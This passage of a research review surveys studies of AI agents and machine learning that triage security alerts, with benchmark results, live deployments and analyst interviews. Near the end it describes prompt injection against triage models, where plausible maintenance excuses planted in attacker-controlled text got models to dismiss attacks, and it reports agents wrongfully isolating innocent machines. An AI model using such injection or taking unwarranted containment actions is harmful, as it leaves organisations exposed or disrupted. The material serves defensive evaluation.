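Few trials have been completed, partly because they are difficult to arrange. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) describes a plan to test whether better-matched confidence signals improve triage, with 25 students and 15 practitioners, but postpones it for lack of resources and ethics approval. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) proposes a more demanding experiment, in which senior and junior analysts would triage alerts under time pressure, with and without a language model. Researchers would vary the model's reasoning, sources and confidence indicators to find out which encourage over-reliance. Microsoft's participants had an incentive to hurry but no fixed deadline, so it is still unknown how many more wrong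 "benign" verdicts analysts would accept with a full queue.

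## Benchmarks and simulations of AI agents that triage alerts

Bono had to plant errors in a phishing agent's output to see how analysts would react. To measure how often an agent makes mistakes on its own, researchers test it without analysts on alerts whose correct answers are known. Some also simulate what would happen if the agent's verdicts took effect immediately. These tests cover more alerts than the trials with analysts, and many record each search the agent makes, so researchers can see where an investigation failed.

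### From alert to verdict

*CORTEX* describes a system that divides triage among several agents, each a language model with its own instructions. In one example, multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, was removed from an employee's account. The first agent recognises the type of alert and picks a matching list of checks, in effect hypothesising that someone may have taken over the account. The second agent queries the staff directory and finds that the account dates from 2019, so this is not a new employee setting up a login. The third agent compares the evidence with the system's rules, which require escalation whenever a login check is removed, and writes a report. When an alert matches several lists, the system escalates it if any one of them leads to escalation.

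Each step can fail. The hypothesis determines what evidence the agent looks for, so a narrow one leaves relevant evidence unchecked. In another *CORTEX* example, someone invited an outside guest into a company's finance group. The system checked whether the guest had administrator rights, found none, and classed the alert as needing no action. It did not check who had sent the invitation or why.

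Searches for evidence also fail. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) had 11 language models investigate 25 attack scenarios and answer 229 questions about them. Models mistyped commands, repeated the same command without progress, or gave up after a few attempts. Early failures carried over into later steps. For instance, a model that could not extract a malicious document from recorded network traffic could not analyse the document. Some models also misread the evidence they had. When asked who was scanning the network, weaker models named the address that had sent the most traffic, while stronger ones looked for the pattern of a scan.

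The final verdict can also be wrong, most seriously when it closes an alert about a real threat. In the *CORTEX* results, the system raised the F1 score for alerts that needed action from 0.66 to 0.78 and cut the reported false-positive rate from 24.9 to 14.2 per cent, compared with a single agent using the same tools. It took 152 seconds per alert instead of 45. These results do not clearly show how often the system missed real threats, because the paper does not report recall separately and defines its false-positive rate by "non-actionable predictions that disagree with ground truth", which would normally be missed threats.

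### Why agents missed attacks in ALERT-BENCH

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) counted missed attacks directly in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*. They replayed logs from a four-day attack scenario through a working SIEM and sampled 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from the attack. In this benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, an agent receives one alert and must decide what else to search for. The team tested five common ways of organising an agent's reasoning, all with OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

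| Method | How it works | Attack alerts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then decides | 91 (40%) |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own verdict | 115 (51%) |
| ReAct | Uses each result to choose the next search | 116 (52%) |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three investigations and takes a majority vote | 122 (54%) |
| Chain-of-Verification | Writes and answers checking questions, then revises | 158 (70%) |

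The simplest method missed the fewest attacks and cost the least. Chain-of-Verification processed more than six times as much text per alert and performed worst. When agents reviewed their own work, they usually introduced more errors than they fixed. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong verdicts but overturned 79 right ones, and Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and overturned 132. Self-Refine made most of its changes without any new evidence.

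Many of the missed attacks followed searches that found nothing. When none of its searches returned a record, ReAct dismissed 98.6 per cent of attack alerts, compared with 30.3 per cent when at least one did. An empty result may only mean that the agent searched for the wrong name or hour, but the agents tended to treat it as evidence that the alert was harmless. This habit looks successful when most alerts in the queue are harmless. Across the five methods, investigations that found no records led to 937 correct dismissals and 211 missed attacks.

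Those 211 were about a third of the 602 misses, so empty searches cannot explain most of the misses. The link is also only a correlation. An event's isolation may explain both why it has few related records and why it is hard to recognise.

### What AIDA changed

Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, which separates investigation from review. One agent, the Strategist, chooses the searches and proposes a verdict. An ordinary program runs the searches and records whether each one found something, found nothing or failed. A second agent, the Adversary, receives this evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning, and looks for weaknesses in the proposed verdict. A third, the Judge, decides or asks for more evidence. The Judge can close an alert only if there is a positive reason to consider it harmless or the investigation is sufficiently complete.

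In one case, a user had logged in to a mail server seven times in three minutes from the same internal address. The Strategist proposed "attack" with 95 per cent confidence because the timing looked automated. The Adversary objected that none of the logins had failed or come from outside the network, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge correctly closed the alert.

AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1 per cent, compared with 40.4 per cent for Direct-Prompt. It sent analysts 230 alerts, of which 218 were attacks and 12 were harmless. This was 18.4 per cent of all alerts, compared with about 11 per cent for Direct-Prompt. Nearly all of the extra alerts were therefore attacks that Direct-Prompt, the simpler agent, would have closed. AIDA took 13 seconds and cost about 11 cents per alert.

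To find out which parts mattered, the team removed agents one at a time and tested each version on 300 of the alerts, including 54 from the attack.

| Version | Attack alerts missed | Harmless alerts escalated | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist alone | 4 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary | 3 | 9 | 14,589 |
| Strategist and Judge | 2 | 4 | 15,383 |
| All three | 4 | 1 | 36,988 |

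The Strategist alone missed only 7 per cent of the attack alerts, so most of the improvement did not depend on a debate between agents. The Strategist's instructions are a more likely cause. They include warnings that a missed attack is worse than a needless escalation, that the alert itself may be the only sign of a scan, and that finding no related events does not make an alert harmless. The experiment did not test the Strategist without these instructions, so this explanation is unconfirmed. The Judge reduced false escalations. On the full set, it overturned the Strategist 31 times, each time closing a harmless alert that the Strategist would have escalated. It never triggered a second round of searches.

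The benchmark was also easier than its size suggests. Two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A filter that escalated everything from those two rules would have missed five attack alerts and raised no false alarms, which is better than AIDA on both counts. Nobody could have known this in advance, but the team had adjusted AIDA's instructions on 170 other alerts from the same scenario, so a second scenario with other kinds of attack and unchanged instructions is important evidence. Of the 337 alerts in that scenario, 20 were attack alerts. AIDA caught 19 of them and escalated two harmless alerts. It missed one because the Strategist searched for a web address that the attacker had requested only once during a long scan. The search returned only the original alert, and all three agents agreed to close it.

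### SIR-Bench and its human baseline

Amazon Web Services tested its own agent on cloud incidents. In *SIR-Bench*, Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) replayed variations of 129 patterns from past incidents in real cloud accounts, producing 475 attacks and 319 false alarms. The agent detected 97.1 per cent of the attacks and rejected 73.4 per cent of the false alarms, so it missed 14 attacks and escalated 85 false alarms.

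The rejection figure may be too high, because the paper's rates for each type of incident imply that about 219 of the 319 false alarms were rejected, or 69 per cent. The detection rates by type agree with the overall detection rate.

Begimher and colleagues compare the agent with tier 2 analysts, who they say detect 85 to 90 per cent of attacks and reject 70 to 80 per cent of false alarms. They attribute these ranges to "SOC operational data" but do not say how many analysts or alerts the data cover, over what period, or how the correct answers were established. The last omission matters most because a SOC cannot calculate its recall from its own tickets. No analysts worked through the 794 cases for comparison. The agent caught nearly all the simulated attacks, but the results do not establish that it outperforms people.

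The agent sometimes reached a correct verdict without a thorough investigation. For each attack, security engineers had listed facts beyond those in the alert that an investigator should discover. The agent reportedly found 41.9 per cent of these facts overall, but that is also the figure for its best type of incident. Weighting the four types by their number of attacks gives about 34 per cent. The scoring compared wording, so it may have missed facts that the agent expressed differently. Even so, an analyst who takes over such a case may still have much of the investigation to do.

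### When the agent can act

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) simulated a company modelled on public descriptions of Google's infrastructure. A two-day run contained 73 scored attacks, and the detection software raised alerts on 39 of them. Canale compared automatic containment with a policy of having a person review every alert. Under automatic containment, the system immediately isolated the affected account or machine if the verdict was "malicious" with at least 80 per cent confidence, and closed the alert if the verdict was "benign". A person reviewed the remaining alerts.

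| | Human review of every alert | Automatic containment |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to contain | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Human reviews a day | 76 | 6 |
| Automatic actions a day | None | 16, of which 2 wrongful |

Automatic containment cut reviews by 92 per cent but contained only about half as many attacks as human review. The median times make it look better than it was, because they exclude attacks that were never contained. Over the day and a half that Canale scored, human review took about 105 more reviews and contained 15 more attacks, or about seven extra reviews for each extra attack contained. At ten minutes per review, that is 70 minutes of work per extra attack, which most organisations would accept. In practice it would take more work, because attacks were unusually frequent in the simulation, at about 49 a day on a company of 200 people.

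The simulated reviewers take time but make no mistakes, so 32 is optimistic. If they recognised 66 per cent of attacks, as junior analysts in Kersten and colleagues' study did without a structured process, they would contain about 21, still more than the automatic policy. If they recognised less than 53 per cent, they would contain fewer than the automatic policy.

The main weakness of the automatic policy was that it closed alerts about real attacks. In a separate test on the same run, language models removed about 90 per cent of the false alarms, but Google's small Gemini 3.1 flash-lite also closed every alert on 17 of the 39 detected attacks, and its larger Gemini 4 did so on 12. Neither model cited an event that was absent from the evidence, so fabrication did not cause these errors. Canale does not identify which model supplied the verdicts for the containment test.

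Requiring the software to be more confident before it acted helped only slightly. With a threshold of 95 per cent, it took 14 actions a day on average, of which 1.3 were wrong. Canale had more success with a fixed policy that sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts and left the rest to Gemini 4. In three simulated periods, the model missed none of the 25 attacks that depended on its decision, but in three new periods it missed 4 of 23.

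Other models also acted too readily. In *OpenSec*, Barnes (2026) had four of them respond to a simulated break-in that continued while they investigated. Each model handled 40 episodes and could isolate computers, block web domains or reset accounts.

| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrongful containment | Containments preceded by a check of trusted evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
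| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 42.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 39.2% |

All four models identified the real threat whenever they acted, but they often also contained innocent targets. These are percentages of episodes, so they are not comparable with the 2 wrongful actions in 16 that Canale found. Barnes also reports a little over four wrongful actions for every ten correct ones, which would make roughly 30 per cent of actions wrongful. Every episode included a real attack, and the instructions listed all the containment tools with examples, which may have encouraged the models to use them.

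### Older models and newer ones

Most of these results come from models that developers have since surpassed.

| Test | Model | Stronger models by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| *CORTEX* | GPT-5 mini, according to its published prompts | Yes |
| Jajodia and colleagues | 11 models, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes |
| ALERT-BENCH and AIDA | GPT-4.1; AIDA also with five open-weight models | Yes |
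| SIR-Bench | An unnamed "frontier LLM" | Very probably |
| Barnes | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, DeepSeek 3.2 | Yes |
| Canale | Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and Gemini 4 | Gemini 4 is Google's current generation |

Newer models make fewer mistakes in triage. Jajodia and colleagues gave four models 135 alerts, 55 of them real threats. The older GPT-4o-mini caught 47 threats and correctly rejected 46 of the 80 false alarms, while GPT-5 caught 52 and rejected all 80. The gain was much larger for false alarms than for missed threats. Model size is a poor guide to accuracy. AIDA scored as well with Qwen3.5 9B, which is small enough to run on one graphics card, as with GPT-4.1, and far worse with some models many times larger than Qwen. Even Gemini 4 closed alerts on real attacks, so a SOC cannot assume that upgrading its model will prevent such mistakes.

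### Conditions missing from the tests

Attacks made up 18 per cent of the main ALERT-BENCH sample and 60 per cent of SIR-Bench, but only about 1 per cent of alerts in the earlier worked example, which had about 1,000 false alerts and 10 real ones a day. At their measured error rates, AIDA would escalate about 21 of those alerts a day, nearly half of them real, while Amazon's agent would escalate about 276, fewer than 4 per cent of them real. Checking those 276 alerts at ten minutes each would take 46 hours. The two agents have almost identical detection rates, so the difference comes almost entirely from how many false alarms they reject. AIDA's result is probably optimistic, because three rules produced 96 per cent of the harmless alerts in ALERT-BENCH.

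Real logs also have gaps, and SIR-Bench gives an indication of their effect. Its agent relied on Amazon's record of actions in a cloud account, which does not show what programs do inside a machine, and it rejected only 48 per cent of false alarms about malicious files. Canale's simulation assumed nearly complete records. When Canale ran the detection software on real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the software almost never found the attackers without raising too many false alarms, so a triage agent would have had almost nothing to investigate.

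Judging some alerts requires local knowledge. Three attack alerts in ALERT-BENCH had log lines identical to harmless ones apart from the time and a process number, and AIDA missed all three. Tsegai and colleagues suggest connecting such agents to records of staff roles and approved maintenance. These records would help agents judge alerts caused by planned work, but not those caused by unrecorded habits, such as the university's tunnel alert.

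Attackers can also adapt to the agent, since they control some of the text it reads, such as the names of their own programs. Canale let an AI attacker rewrite such text repeatedly, seeing only the verdict after each attempt. Within eight attempts it persuaded flash-lite to dismiss 56 per cent of the attacks that the model had not already dismissed. Gemini 4 dismissed 17 per cent after one attempt and no more after four. The successful texts were plausible excuses, for example that an engineer was doing routine maintenance, while orders such as "ignore previous instructions" rarely worked. Barnes found the same pattern when instructions were hidden in the evidence. Crude instructions influenced the models in 0 to 7 per cent of episodes, compared with 15 to 25 per cent for instructions that fitted the context.

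Canale's complete system detected 88 per cent of attacks of the types used to tune its rules, but only 17 per cent of attacks of types added later. Most attacks of the later types never produced an alert for the agent to judge, so better triage could not have caught them.

No analyst read the agents' reports in any of these tests. The tests count an escalated attack as caught, even though an analyst could still dismiss it. In Microsoft's trial, analysts recognised 88 per cent of the phishing emails that the agent had correctly flagged. At that rate, AIDA and its analysts together would catch 85 per cent of the attack alerts, compared with 97 per cent for AIDA alone.

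## Measurements from working cyber security operations centres

Testing AI in a working SOC can reveal effects that a benchmark leaves out, because the SOC has real staff and months of real alerts. However, those alerts don't come with correct answers, as a benchmark's do. Few researchers have run such tests. Ndichu and colleagues searched for studies of AI that screens alerts and graded 87 of them by test setting.

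| Setting | Studies |
|---|---|
| Real SOC alerts or live operation, peer-reviewed | 6 |
| Real operations, but a vendor's own trial or an unreviewed paper | 2 |
| Measurement of a SOC's alerts, with no tool tested | 1 |
| Public benchmarks or simulated attacks | 65 |
| Small, synthetic or heavily simplified tests | 13 |

Even the first row overstates the evidence. Four of its six studies share authors with the survey, although other members of the survey team graded them. The other two, the alert-clustering method of Ghadermazi and colleagues and a system called DeepCASE, used recorded alerts. Thirty studies examined software that pieces alerts together into a single attack, but none used a working SOC. Only one of the 87 studies covered more than one environment. Ndichu and colleagues also found very few reports of failure, so the published successes probably give too favourable a picture.

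### Nineteen months of alerts at a supercomputing centre

*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, is the one study that only measured alerts. It was done at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, which has more than 17,000 users and a SOC of nine people. The researchers analysed 115.6 million alerts that the centre's network monitor raised between 2018 and 2022. Their data did not include alerts from individual computers or commercial tools, so the SOC's full load was larger. With help from two of the SOC's analysts, they sorted the 14.4 million alerts from December 2020 onwards by cause.

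| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True attacks, which compromised a system or did damage | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Attack attempts, which failed | 3,948,645 | 27.4% |
| Benign triggers | 7,057,012 | 48.9% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.7% |

Nearly all the attack attempts were scans, in which an outsider tries many addresses in search of a weak one. Among the benign triggers, 2.7 million alerts came from security firms that were testing the network with the SOC's agreement, and 2.6 million recorded that logging had failed. Sorting them took a lot of manual work because the SOC had not documented every harmless cause. The most persistent apparent attacker, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the SOC had set up to test the blocking system.

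The 1,114 alerts behind the figure of 0.01 per cent, which Ndichu and colleagues also cite, came from only three attacks, and 1,101 of them came from one. In that attack, in November 2021, an intruder entered a database through an account that had no password, then used the machine to scan other networks and guess passwords. Without it, the count would be 13 alerts in 14.4 million. The share of alerts linked to attacks therefore depends heavily on how many alerts each attack triggers, and a SOC that wants a base rate for planning should count attacks as well as alerts.

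The unknown quarter of the alerts may include attacks that the SOC missed. If only one in a thousand of those alerts belonged to an attack, the total would be four times as high.

Forensic reports document 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022. The SOC found seven of them through network alerts. Account owners reported two others, and other people or tools found the remaining two. The attackers in these last four cases all used stolen accounts. Three of them did things that barely stood out on the network, such as copying credentials or sending a few phishing emails, and the fourth mined cryptocurrency. Better triage of the network alerts could not have caught these four attacks, which was also true of many attacks in Canale's simulation.

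People were also slow to act on some alerts that did arrive. In the database attack, the first alert came at 03:44, two minutes after the break-in, but an analyst didn't cut the machine off until 07:11. By then it had produced 1,100 alerts, while the average machine produced 0.14 in four hours. Across two decades of forensic reports, attacks began more often outside working hours, but the SOC discovered most of them during working hours, with a peak between 8 and 10 a.m. An AI tool that noticed such a machine at night could prevent hours of damage, even if it didn't save analysts much work. Yang and colleagues found that all three attacks produced rare combinations of alerts, which would help software rank machines. Three cases are too few to establish how well this would work.

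Besides triaging alerts, analysts investigate attacks. For the 28 attacks with usable dates, the investigation after discovery lasted 53 days on average, partly because analysts had trouble linking one log to another.

### Why alert counts fall

The centre received about 134,700 network alerts a day before September 2020 and about 25,000 a day from December 2020. Between these periods, it introduced a system that automatically blocks addresses behind certain alerts. The 81 per cent fall cannot be attributed to automation alone. In early 2018, a new variant of the Mirai malware had flooded the network with scans, which inflated the earlier average, and the centre had also refined its detection rules. The later figure still includes the alerts that the blocking system dealt with, so the fall does not measure how much work the system took off analysts.

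A better measure is the share of alerts the system handled without an analyst in the later period, which was 44.9 per cent. That left about 13,800 alerts a day. If all nine members of the SOC had done nothing else for eight hours every day, they would have had 19 seconds per alert, so they cannot have examined them individually.

Before-and-after comparisons are especially unreliable when a SOC buys a tool because its alert queue has become unmanageable. An exceptional month is usually followed by a more ordinary one, with or without the tool. A SOC may also make several changes at once, as in 2010 and 2011, when the supercomputing centre expanded its logging and monitoring, hired staff and introduced a second login check. The number of successful attacks changed afterwards, but Yang and colleagues decline to attribute this to the upgrade, since the attackers' habits may have changed too.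 A SOC could get a clearer answer by switching a tool on for a random half of its alerts, so that both halves come from the same weeks and attackers.

The number of alerts depends on how the software counts them. The centre's monitor combined repeated scans from one source into a single summary, which shortened the queue but left out the addresses of the scanned machines. The researchers had to recover those addresses from the network's connection logs, which raised the count from 14.4 million alerts to 49.5 million. The SOC keeps the logs for only two years, so the addresses can't be recovered for older alerts.

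### Exclusions that nobody removes

Since benign triggers make up so much of the queue, a SOC can often save time by improving the rules that raise them. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that network detection rules created more unnecessary work when they relied on indirect signs of an attack, raised an alert for every repetition, or did not separate successful attacks from failed ones. Rules that matched a general characteristic also created more work, although they were meant to catch more kinds of attack. A SOC that applied these findings reduced its workload and kept its coverage.

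Adding an exclusion, a condition under which a rule raises no alert, is much quicker than rewriting the rule, which takes skill and testing. For example, one public rule raises an alert when someone deletes or disables certain scheduled tasks in Windows, including those of Microsoft's antivirus program, Defender. Defender removes and recreates its own tasks during upgrades, so every upgrade triggered the rule. In December 2022, a maintainer excluded all actions by machine accounts, which belong to computers instead of people. This was a sensible fix, but the rule no longer detects an attacker who deletes or disables these tasks through a machine account.

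Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, examined nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules that SOCs can translate for their own SIEM. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. Of the rules whose exclusions ever changed, 86 per cent ended up narrower than they had started. An estimated 86.7 per cent of exclusions were still in force after three years.

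Earlier research found a more reassuring median of 114.5 hours before maintainers restored a rule, but it counted only changes that maintainers later reversed. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran used a method that also includes exclusions still in force at the end of the period.

They attribute the build-up of exclusions to the fact that adding one takes less effort than removing it. Someone adds an exclusion when the noise appears and the reason is obvious. To remove it years later, a maintainer has to find out why it exists, whether the reason still holds and what now depends on it, and nobody is assigned to do this. Maintainers do not seem to take more care where a mistake would do more harm, since exclusions lasted about as long in rules that were the collection's only defence against an attack technique as in other rules.

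The danger of an exclusion depends on whether an attacker can meet its condition. Some exclusions name a protected system folder, where an attacker needs special privileges to place a program. Others name only a file, and an attacker can give a malicious program that name. An ordinary program could satisfy 64.1 per cent of the exclusions based on a file's location or name. A SOC with limited time could review those first.

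Dhananjeyan and Kumaran analysed the text of shared rules, without any SOC's alerts, so the study does not show how many attacks went undetected. Individual SOCs may also manage their local exclusions better or worse than the shared rules suggest. A human checker disagreed with about one in six of the exclusions the study's method identified. Still, the findings cast doubt on any claim of lower alert volume that comes without a test of what the rules no longer detect.

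### DeepCASE and the effect of rarer attacks

Machine learning can judge alerts by their context, without anyone having to write an exclusion for each harmless case. DeepCASE, published in 2022, looks at the alerts that preceded a new one on the same machine. According to *On the Effect of Ruleset Tuning and Data Imbalance* (Teuwen, Baggen and colleagues, 2025), a neural network learns which of the earlier alerts help to predict the new one. The software then groups alerts with similar histories, and an analyst labels a sample from each group. The software gives the whole group the most serious label in the sample and automatically applies that label to later alerts that resemble the group. An alert goes to an analyst if the network is unsure, the type of alert is new or no group is similar enough.

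The developers tested DeepCASE on 10.5 million recorded alerts from a real SOC, including 45,100 that concerned attacks. According to Ndichu and colleagues, it reduced analysts' workload by 90.5 per cent and underestimated the risk in fewer than 0.001 per cent of cases. Workload here means the number of alerts to inspect, not the effort of inspecting them. If that error rate applies to all 10.5 million alerts, DeepCASE underestimated the risk of up to 105 alerts, a number equal to about 0.2 per cent of the attack alerts.

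Teuwen and colleagues tested DeepCASE on a harder dataset. A SOC gave them 24.5 million alerts from five weeks on the network of an educational institution. No incident had occurred in that time, so they replayed ten successful attacks, which produced 616 alerts. Attack alerts were about 170 times rarer than in the original test. The researchers also made versions of the data with fewer harmless alerts by removing the output of noisy rules, as the SOC later did. This tuning had other effects, such as shrinking the dataset, so they built further versions that varied those properties separately to isolate the effect of rarity.

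The imbalance between harmless and attack alerts made DeepCASE's classifications worse and its explanations less correct. These explanations show an analyst which earlier alerts mattered most, and nobody had checked their correctness before. Teuwen and colleagues conclude that tuning noisy rules first can help the AI. A SOC therefore should not treat an AI filter as a substitute for maintaining its rules, although the SigmaHQ history suggests that careless tuning can also remove real threats.

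The retest does not predict how well DeepCASE would perform in that SOC. All the attack alerts fell in the data reserved for testing, so the researchers copied some into the training data to give the software attack examples to learn from. They accept that this may inflate its scores and use the results only to compare versions of the data. A SOC with no recent incidents would have the same shortage of attack examples.

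### Automatic closing at Sophos

The system in *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* went further, because it closed alerts in a working SOC. Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025) trained a model to predict what analysts would do with an alert at Sophos, a security company that monitors the networks of many customers. The analysts either close an alert or add it to an investigation, which they send to the customer.

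The model scores each alert mainly on what analysts did with similar alerts over the past day, week and month. Its inputs include how often analysts investigated the same type of alert for this customer and for all customers, what they did with alerts about the same user or machine, and how long ago that type of alert last appeared. If analysts have been dismissing a customer's scan alerts for weeks, the next one gets a low score. If an analyst has just marked an account as compromised, new alerts about that account score higher within minutes. AACT closes alerts below a chosen score and ranks the rest, and analysts can see which factors produced each score.

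Over six months, AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61 per cent of them. To estimate how often AACT made mistakes, Sophos regularly sent analysts a sample, covering every type of alert, of those that AACT would otherwise have closed. Turcotte and colleagues used these samples to estimate a false-negative rate of 1.36 per cent. For all but two of the false negatives, the same security event had set off other alerts that AACT correctly passed on.

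In the six months of data used to develop the model, analysts investigated 13 per cent of alerts. If the same share of the 3.1 million alerts deserved investigation, a false-negative rate of 1.36 per cent would mean about 5,700 wrongly closed alerts, or 220 a week across all customers. Turcotte and colleagues give the figure as less than one a week per customer.

The team did not measure analysts' time or effort. If each closed alert would have taken an analyst just one minute to dismiss, AACT saved about 31,500 hours in six months, less the time spent on the samples. The team says customers were notified noticeably sooner, but gives no figures or comparison group. Sophos also evaluated its own system.

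| System | Test | Alerts kept from analysts | Missed threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic blocking at the supercomputing centre | 19 months of live operation | 45% | Not measured |
| DeepCASE | 10.5 million recorded alerts | 91% | Risk underestimated in under 0.001% of cases |
| AACT | Six months of live operation | 61% | 1.36%, judged by analysts |

The percentages are not comparable across systems, since each system started with a different queue. Sophos had removed duplicates and applied other filters before the alerts reached AACT, so the ones that were easiest to remove were already gone. When Turcotte and colleagues ran AACT on unfiltered alerts from simulated networks, it removed 95 per cent of them.

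That simulation also had correct answers that did not come from analysts. AACT missed 9 per cent of the attack alerts, far more than in live use, although the cut-off score was different. A simple rule based only on how often each type of alert had recently been malicious missed 12 per cent while removing the same number of alerts. DeepCASE missed 33 per cent by the team's count, but this includes alerts that it left unclassified and would have passed to an analyst. Without those, it missed 7 per cent. A SOC should therefore try a simple count of past decisions before it pays for a more complex system.

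### When analysts' decisions are the correct answers

The live error rate for AACT measures how often AACT disagrees with analysts. If AACT closes an alert about a real attack and an analyst would also have dismissed it, the closure counts as correct.

Suppose that analysts recognise 89 of 100 alerts about real attacks, which was the recall of Kersten and colleagues' junior analysts when they followed a structured process. A system with AACT's error rate would wrongly close about one of the 89. The analysts would have labelled the other 11 harmless, so those would not count as misses. The SOC would report a miss rate of 1.36 per cent when it had missed 12 per cent. If the analysts recognised only 66, as the group without the process did, the SOC would miss 35 per cent and still report 1.36 per cent.

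Most of those misses would have happened without the AI. But when an analyst wrongly dismisses an alert, AACT's record for that type of alert shifts towards "harmless", which makes AACT more likely to close the next one before anyone sees it. Both events that AACT missed entirely followed wrong labels by analysts. Turcotte and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They say customers report most wrong labels and Sophos corrects these before it next trains the model, but customers can report only the mistakes they notice.

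AACT has some protection against such errors because it does not train on its own closures, and the samples keep supplying new human decisions. Its record of past decisions covers only the last 30 days, so a mistake eventually loses its influence, whereas an exclusion in a detection rule stays until somebody removes it. Turcotte and colleagues also suggest giving more weight to experienced analysts and to labels that several analysts agree on.

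None of this reveals attacks that every analyst dismisses. To find those, a SOC needs evidence from outside the triage process. Yang and colleagues used forensic reports, which included attacks that users had reported. Teuwen and colleagues replayed known attacks, as Rosso and colleagues had in their experiment with students. Forensic reports cover real attacks, but only those that somebody eventually detected. When testers replay attacks, they know for certain which attacks took place, but they can include only the ones they thought of.

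### What analysts asked GPT-4

In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) analysed 3,090 queries that 45 security analysts sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts worked at eSentire, a company that monitors customers' networks, and had volunteered to try GPT-4 during their normal work. More than half of them did first-line triage.

Analysts mostly asked GPT-4 for help with understanding and writing. According to Ndichu and colleagues' summary, analysts asked it to explain, analyse or write commands, such as an instruction found in a computer's logs, in 31 per cent of queries, and to write or edit text in 22 per cent. In 41 per cent of conversations, the analyst asked only one question. Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts used the model to make sense of evidence and kept the important decisions for themselves. They recommend that designers make such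 assistants present evidence instead of recommendations.

The analysts may have preferred to decide for themselves, but they also had little reason to ask GPT-4 for a verdict. It ran in a separate browser page with no access to the internet or the SOC's systems, and company policy forbade analysts from entering confidential data. It could explain a suspicious command but could not check who had run it or what else had happened on the machine. The triage agents described earlier can look up such facts and offer a verdict without being asked, so we cannot predict from the eSentire logs how analysts would treat those agents.

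The effect on workload is even harder to judge. Analysts sent an average of about seven queries a month each, and a few heavy users accounted for much of the total, so the tool can have changed only a small part of the job for most participants. Use grew over the ten months, which suggests that some analysts found it worthwhile, but a query might have replaced a long web search or added a step to a task the analyst could have done alone. The researchers studied what analysts asked, not whether the answers were right, so the logs do not show how often wrong explanations misled analysts.

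If researchers matched each query to the ticket the analyst was working on, they could compare handling times with those of similar tickets. However, analysts may have used GPT-4 mainly when they were stuck, which would make a useful assistant appear to slow them down.

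## What analysts say in interviews and surveys

The eSentire logs record what analysts asked a language model, but not whether the answers made their work easier. Other researchers have asked analysts such questions directly, and the replies are the main evidence on mental effort, which few of the trials measured. The replies also show that analysts define "false positive" in different ways.

### False positives and benign triggers

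The figure in the title of *99% False Positives* comes from a single remark. Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed 21 people at seven SOCs, five of them in the UK, and one lead analyst said, from impression rather than a count, that "99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". An incident responder at a different SOC said that most alerts were benign triggers. Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that the 99 per cent were mostly benign triggers, but this combines one person's estimate with another's experience at a different SOC. At the supercomputing centre that Yang and colleagues studied, only about half of the alerts were benign triggers.

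Before the interviews, the team surveyed 20 practitioners. Fourteen agreed that their tools frequently report a security event when there is none, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. Those who gave figures differed widely on how many alerts were real threats. One found 1 in every 100, while another found 50 in every 200.

Interviewees recognised benign triggers by knowing the organisation. One customer sold a fold-down table under a name that matched "drop table", a command that deletes part of a database, so every sale set off an alert for a database attack. Another customer's traffic stopped on Fridays, which looked suspicious until the analysts learned the customer's working week. At one SOC, analysts investigated a flood of unusual network messages before discovering that colleagues had installed a new security tool without telling them. Companies that monitor other organisations'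 networks often lack this knowledge because customers limit what they share. Some interviewees said that analysts at such companies escalate doubtful alerts to avoid looking incompetent or being fined.

An earlier interview study by Kokulu and others (2019) seems to contradict these complaints. As Alahmadi and colleagues summarise it, practitioners did not regard false positives as a significant problem and were more concerned about poor visibility of the machines they protected, tools that were hard to use, and weak training and communication. According to *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, the practitioners also described managers who focused on metrics while analysts cared about usability.

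The two studies may disagree less than they appear to. Someone who uses "false positive" only for a tool's errors could say that false positives are rare and still spend most of a shift closing benign triggers. People may also consider false positives frequent without ranking them as the SOC's worst problem. A more accurate AI detector would reduce faulty alerts but leave the benign triggers, which require knowledge of the organisation to resolve.

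From the interviewees' complaints, Alahmadi and colleagues derived five properties of a useful alert:

- Reliable: the tool looks for signs that do not keep changing, as attackers' internet addresses do, and its makers count faulty alerts separately from benign triggers.
- Explainable: the alert gives the reason it fired, in terms that an analyst can check.
- Analytical: the tool helps analysts pursue their own questions, such as which programs were running on a server.
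- Contextual: the alert takes account of the network and the business, including its working hours.
- Transferable: the SOC can adapt the tool to the systems it monitors.

The team did not test whether analysts judge alerts with these properties more quickly. Only two of the 20 survey respondents used machine-learning tools, so the list mostly reflects frustration with older software.

### From false alarms to missed attacks

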